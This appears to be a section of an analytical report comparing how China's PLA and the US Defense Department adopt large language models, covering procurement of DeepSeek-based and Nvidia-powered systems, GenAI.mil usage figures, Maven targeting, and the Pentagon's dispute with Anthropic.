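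Engineers at arms suppliers use DeepSeek too. In May 2025 a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of the state aircraft maker AVIC, said that his team was using it and praised its potential for aeronautical research. He had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. The Jamestown Foundation says some military trials of DeepSeek systems are under way but gives no details.

DataExa, a company in Xiamen, makes much bolder claims. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* relies largely on the company's own material to describe Tianji, a model DataExa launched in 2023 to plan missions, allocate forces and compile intelligence. One sample question is which radars the aircraft carrier USS George Washington has. Reportedly, a theatre command uses Tianji to organise ammunition transport, and a command academy asks it how a certain tank performs at high altitude.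 A joint operations command centre is said to have cut the time it takes to assess a threat, assign targets and judge the damage to eight seconds.

The eight seconds probably refer to computing time, perhaps in a simulation. They can't include a real strike, because most missiles take longer than that to arrive and nobody can judge the damage before they do. Customers on DataExa's list may not have bought Tianji, because the company has existed since 2014 and sells other software. Part of the list is also old, since it includes the Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in April 2024.

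The technical details of Tianji are easier to believe. It comes in sizes of 7, 14, 72 and at least 130 billion weights, and the 130-billion version apparently needs six Huawei Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per weight, a common format, 130 billion weights take up 260 gigabytes, which would fit in the six chips' combined 384. The three smaller sizes match those of Alibaba's Qwen models, as one would expect if DataExa adapted open-weight models instead of training its own. China: Technosphere also found a procurement document in which DataExa supplies an LLM-based training platform to a customer in Changsha, possibly the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The document is better evidence of a sale than the advertising, but it doesn't show how often anyone uses the platform.

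Other products raise the same doubts. In February 2025 the state arms company NORINCO unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek, though neither DeepSeek nor NORINCO answered the agency's questions. An LLM is poorly suited to steering at that speed, so DeepSeek's model may well handle instructions or planning while other software drives.

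Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify the claim, and the figures are odd. No planning staff could assess a scenario every 17 seconds, as the 48-hour figure would require. The system would have about five thousandths of a second per scenario, far too little for an LLM to reason through each one without a huge bank of chips. Ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment.

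The House committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, a model developer, several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They judged with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a working contact between the bureau and Zhipu, but they did not say what the two sides had discussed. The PLA can obtain Zhipu's open-weight models without a meeting. The visits would matter more if Zhipu were adapting a model for the bureau or sharing an unreleased one, but there is no public evidence of either.

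### Chips

Running an LLM on a closed network requires suitable chips, and PLA buyers have kept asking for American ones. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announces a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of those records mention a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2022, appears in 177 records. The A800, a version Nvidia could legally sell in China for about a year, appears in 70, and the newer H100 in 58.

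WireScreen's headline uses the word "acquiring", while The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which covers the same data, says the PLA "sought" the chips. "Sought" fits the records as a whole better, since WireScreen mentions failed tenders. But some records concern signed contracts. The National University of Defense Technology awarded the largest, worth about $55 million, to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 linked computers.

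These chips have many uses besides running LLMs. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run a password-cracking program. The PLA Rocket Force's engineering university used A100s to train a system that finds targets in satellite and aerial images. WireScreen's totals therefore don't measure how much computing power the PLA has for language models.

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, dismissed the quantities as tiny, saying that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. He is right about training a frontier model, since the cluster would have fewer than 4,000 chips even if each of its 474 computers held eight. But a PLA unit that downloads a model only has to run it. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen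 H100s planned to use a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, so sixteen could run several copies or leave room for fine-tuning.

That request also mixed Chinese and American technology. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the notice is almost certainly a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory was asking for an American model, adapted by DeepSeek, to run on American chips.

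Huawei's chips could end this dependence. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claimed to use only domestic hardware, although Reuters couldn't confirm it. But over two years, 35 patents by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and seven defence-linked universities mentioned Nvidia's A100, while 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Both findings may be right, because patents are slow to reflect a change of supplier.

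WireScreen found that military units often put Nvidia chips in server cases from the Chinese brands Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase looked domestic. Other units rented computing time. The PLA's logistics force signed a deal worth about $2.8 million with the company Paratera, whose chips stay in a commercial data centre. Renting probably suits research better than intelligence work, since a unit is unlikely to want to send its secrets to a commercial provider.

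### How good the downloadable models are

The best models a PLA unit can download are now nearly as capable as the best closed models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models and well ahead of the best American open-weight model. The gap used to be larger. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited a January estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

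The lag depends on the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a wider gap in cyber, the field that most worries the House committees. This is hard to reconcile with the committees' claim that a six-month lag no longer holds there. But the House Homeland Security Committee relies on a comparison of Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview that itself implies a lag of about five months. The two estimates differ by only a month or two, and Epoch AI's gives less reason to suspect a sudden change.

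Some of the Chinese progress may also depend on access to American models. According to the committee's report, federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models. If American companies stopped this, the gap might widen again, though nobody knows by how much.

A PLA unit will usually be further behind than these figures suggest. The laboratory that requested H100s wanted models of 70 and 32 billion weights, much smaller than DeepSeek's full-sized ones. Buying also takes time. CSET found that many AI contracts allowed three to six months for delivery, so even if a unit ordered the best open-weight model on the day of its release, the model might be six to nine months behind the best closed models when it arrived. The contractor could swap in newer weights later, but someone would have to test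 them and transfer them to the closed network. A model of that age is probably good enough for translating documents or drafting reports, but the lag matters more in cyber operations, where the defenders may be using a newer model to find and repair the same weaknesses.

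## What the US military has bought and put to use

The US Department of Defense began its work on LLMs in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study where generative AI could help the department and what risks it carried. The task force sat inside the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. By November 2023, the task force had collected more than 180 possible uses. Hicks said that month that most commercial LLMs were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, a requirement for use in operations.

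The task force closed in December 2024 after sixteen months, and the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over, with about $100 million for pilot projects. The CDAO ran the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The planned pilots ranged from command, intelligence and cyber operations to finance and health records.

### Tools the services built

Parts of the military started using language models before the task force finished. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the unclassified military network, and about 80,000 people tried it in the first few months. The Army built CamoGPT, which had about 4,000 users in early 2025. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its network over data security concerns. American units could also use Llama after Meta exempted them from its ban on military use.

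James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, later called these tools "homebrew, bespoke models". *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes him as saying that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reports that his superior Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the same figure for December 2025. Both can be right only if use barely grew in those eleven months. NIPRGPT alone had reached 80,000 users by the autumn of 2024, so the December figure is probably too low, which makes the later growth look steeper than it was.

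### Four contracts worth up to $200 million each

In June 2025 the CDAO awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon commits money in smaller amounts as it orders work, and can stop far below the ceiling. When it announced OpenAI's contract, it had committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling. Together the four contracts allowed for up to $800 million of spending, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published how much it has paid.

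The contracts were for prototypes. OpenAI was to develop them for both combat and office work, and it gave health care for service members, data on purchasing and cyber defence as examples. The July announcement emphasised "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. For example, it might read a maintenance report, look up the missing part and draft an order for it. As with the PLA's awards, the contracts alone don't prove that anything was delivered.

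### GenAI.mil

Delivery is easier to document from 9 December 2025, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), called Gemini the first of several models. Some employees wondered at first whether the tool was legitimate. According to Joint Base San Antonio, posters around the Pentagon and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reassured them and urged everyone to use it.

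The platform accepts only unclassified material. All its models have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's top security tier for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A supply officer could upload a draft contract or a list of spare parts, but not a classified war plan.

The other models arrived much later than the first announcements implied. In February 2026 the War Department said it would add ChatGPT, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By June the target was early July, according to Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August, more than six months after they were announced.

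ChatGPT Mil, the military version, offers chat, file uploads and custom chatbots for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. Gemini users had already built many such chatbots. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reported in April 2026 that the workforce had made 100,000 "agents". But in September an official with access to the platform complained to DefenseScoop, "I can't build agents", and said GenAI.mil couldn't work inside an email inbox or connect to other software, although Pentagon trainers were teaching sailors to build agents in July. Most likely the official meant programs that act across several systems, while many of the 100,000 are chatbots with saved instructions and a few documents attached.

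### How many people use it

Officials have published many user counts for GenAI.mil, and the two most recent contradict each other. Mazol said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used the platform since its launch. In the same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the 2 million figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of users in one week can't exceed the total since launch. Mazol's total was probably out of date, because Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number at the start of July. The weekly figure could also count visits, so that someone who logged in on three days would be counted three times.

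| Date | Users | What the figure appears to count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January or December 2025 | About 80,000 | Everyone in the department using generative AI, before GenAI.mil | Harper; DefenseScoop |
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | Everyone who had used GenAI.mil so far | DefenseScoop |
| April 2026 | Over 1.2 million | Everyone so far | DefenseScoop |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million | Everyone so far, though some reports said daily users | DefenseScoop |
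| Late June 2026 | Over 1.6 million | Everyone so far | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Everyone so far | Kelley |
| September 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone so far, including about 500,000 near-daily users | Harper |
| One week in September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in that week, or possibly visits | Graham |

The June figure of 1.5 million, which caused the most confusion, was the total number of people using the platform, as DefenseScoop reported. It fits a series of running totals, and three months later Mazol put near-daily users at only about half a million. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, mistook it for the number of daily users. The mistake is understandable, because Michael had spoken of one and a half million people "using AI every day", words that DefenseScoop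 also quoted.

The number of prompts also suggests light use. By May 2026, 1.3 million users had entered 57 million prompts in some five months, an average of about 44 each, or two a week.

Use could be very uneven and still produce an average like this. If 300,000 users had entered 150 prompts each, the other million would have averaged twelve, or perhaps three or four short conversations. Mazol's figure of half a million "power users", about 17 percent of a workforce of three million, suggests a similar split, but he offered it as an impression ("I would say") and did not define heavy use.

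Some of this use comes from pressure. One official told DefenseScoop about an "edict" that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. An employee who pastes in a finished memo to satisfy a boss counts as a user whether or not the memo improves. Even so, hundreds of thousands of people probably use the platform routinely, since few would open it nearly every day just to satisfy a boss.

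### Does it save time?

The evidence for time savings is mostly anecdotal. Michael said that an employee could load the source papers for a report to Congress and have a draft in five hours instead of 200. Glassman described an understaffed team that used GenAI.mil for such a report and said a week later that it was the team's best in five years. He did not name the report or anyone outside the team who had judged it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office claims that the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days".

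A less enthusiastic official told DefenseScoop that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. This is also one person's estimate, but the official had no programme to defend. The official blamed the limits of the military platform, especially its lack of connections to other software, rather than the models.

Neither the Pentagon nor an outside evaluator appears to have published error rates for GenAI.mil or a controlled comparison of work done with and without it. Glassman expects that there won't always be "cold, hard metrics", and compares measuring the platform's benefits to measuring what offices gained when word processors replaced typewriters. That comparison is too generous, because language models can produce false statements that someone has to catch. If a model drafts a report in five hours and two officers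 then spend three days checking its sources, most of the saving is lost. A simple trial could measure this by giving half the teams access and having reviewers grade the reports without knowing which teams had it.

Training lags behind use. By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, but the platform had thirty times as many users. The department is also short of computing power. Cameron Stanley, who ran the CDAO, said in September that the spread of AI into everything scared him because the department lacked the capacity. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in its 2027 budget for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure.

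### Classified networks and the war with Iran

Secret work needs data centres cut off from other systems. Mazol says the Pentagon will put more frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Some are already there, most visibly in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources for commanders.

Reports about Maven are easy to misread because it contains more than one kind of AI. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with image-recognition software that picked out vehicles and people in drone video, and LLMs came years later. For example, the image software might mark a missile launcher in a satellite photograph, and an officer might then ask an LLM to summarise the past week's reports about it. If aircraft later destroyed the launcher, a journalist could truthfully write that AI helped, though the LLM may have contributed only the summary.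 Similarly, Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) counts users of the whole system, and an unknown share of them use its LLMs.

In early March 2026, during the US air campaign against Iran, *The Washington Post* cited unnamed sources who said that Anthropic's Claude was a key part of the operation. According to Capital Brief's summary of the story, Claude was embedded in Maven, which was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a similar account from CBS News. The targeting claims describe Maven as a whole, so it is unclear how much of that work Claude did.

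Two on-the-record statements together make it very likely that US forces used an LLM during the war, but accounts of how they used it still come mainly from unnamed sources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March that he did not want troops to lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations". Michael later confirmed that Maven had moved from Anthropic's models to others, so it must have used Claude before then.

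Michael disputes the most alarming version, saying in June that experts draw up target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could suggest when to strike a target that someone else has chosen, given the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. He was describing possibilities, so his remarks are weak evidence of what happened in Iran. They are also compatible with the *Post*'s account, if people chose the targets and Maven ranked them. Ranking still matters, because if a list holds 500 targets and the aircraft can reach only 50 in a night, the order largely determines which ones are hit. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how often officers overrule the software.

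### The dispute with Anthropic

By then the Pentagon had decided to get rid of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei until the 27th to accept this, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

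On the 27th President Trump told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the move unprecedented. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

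The Pentagon argued that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical tool, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say in operational decisions. The disagreement is partly about who interprets the limits, and the Pentagon wanted its own lawyers to have the final say. For example, government lawyers might approve an officer's request to have Claude search a huge set of phone records for foreign agents, but Anthropic could call the search mass surveillance if some of the phones belong to Americans.

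OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added surveillance guardrails like those Anthropic had wanted after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was heavily criticized. If so, the Pentagon was willing to accept some written limits, and the breakdown with Anthropic may have had as much to do with the wording of the limits and bad relations as with the principle.

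The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She found no real reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that openly enforces limits on the use of its product is not a supply chain risk in the legal sense.

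Meanwhile the military was replacing Claude, but it missed the 180-day deadline of 2 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He cited no tests, and his department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. He was more convincing when he admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind.

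In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre also ran as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
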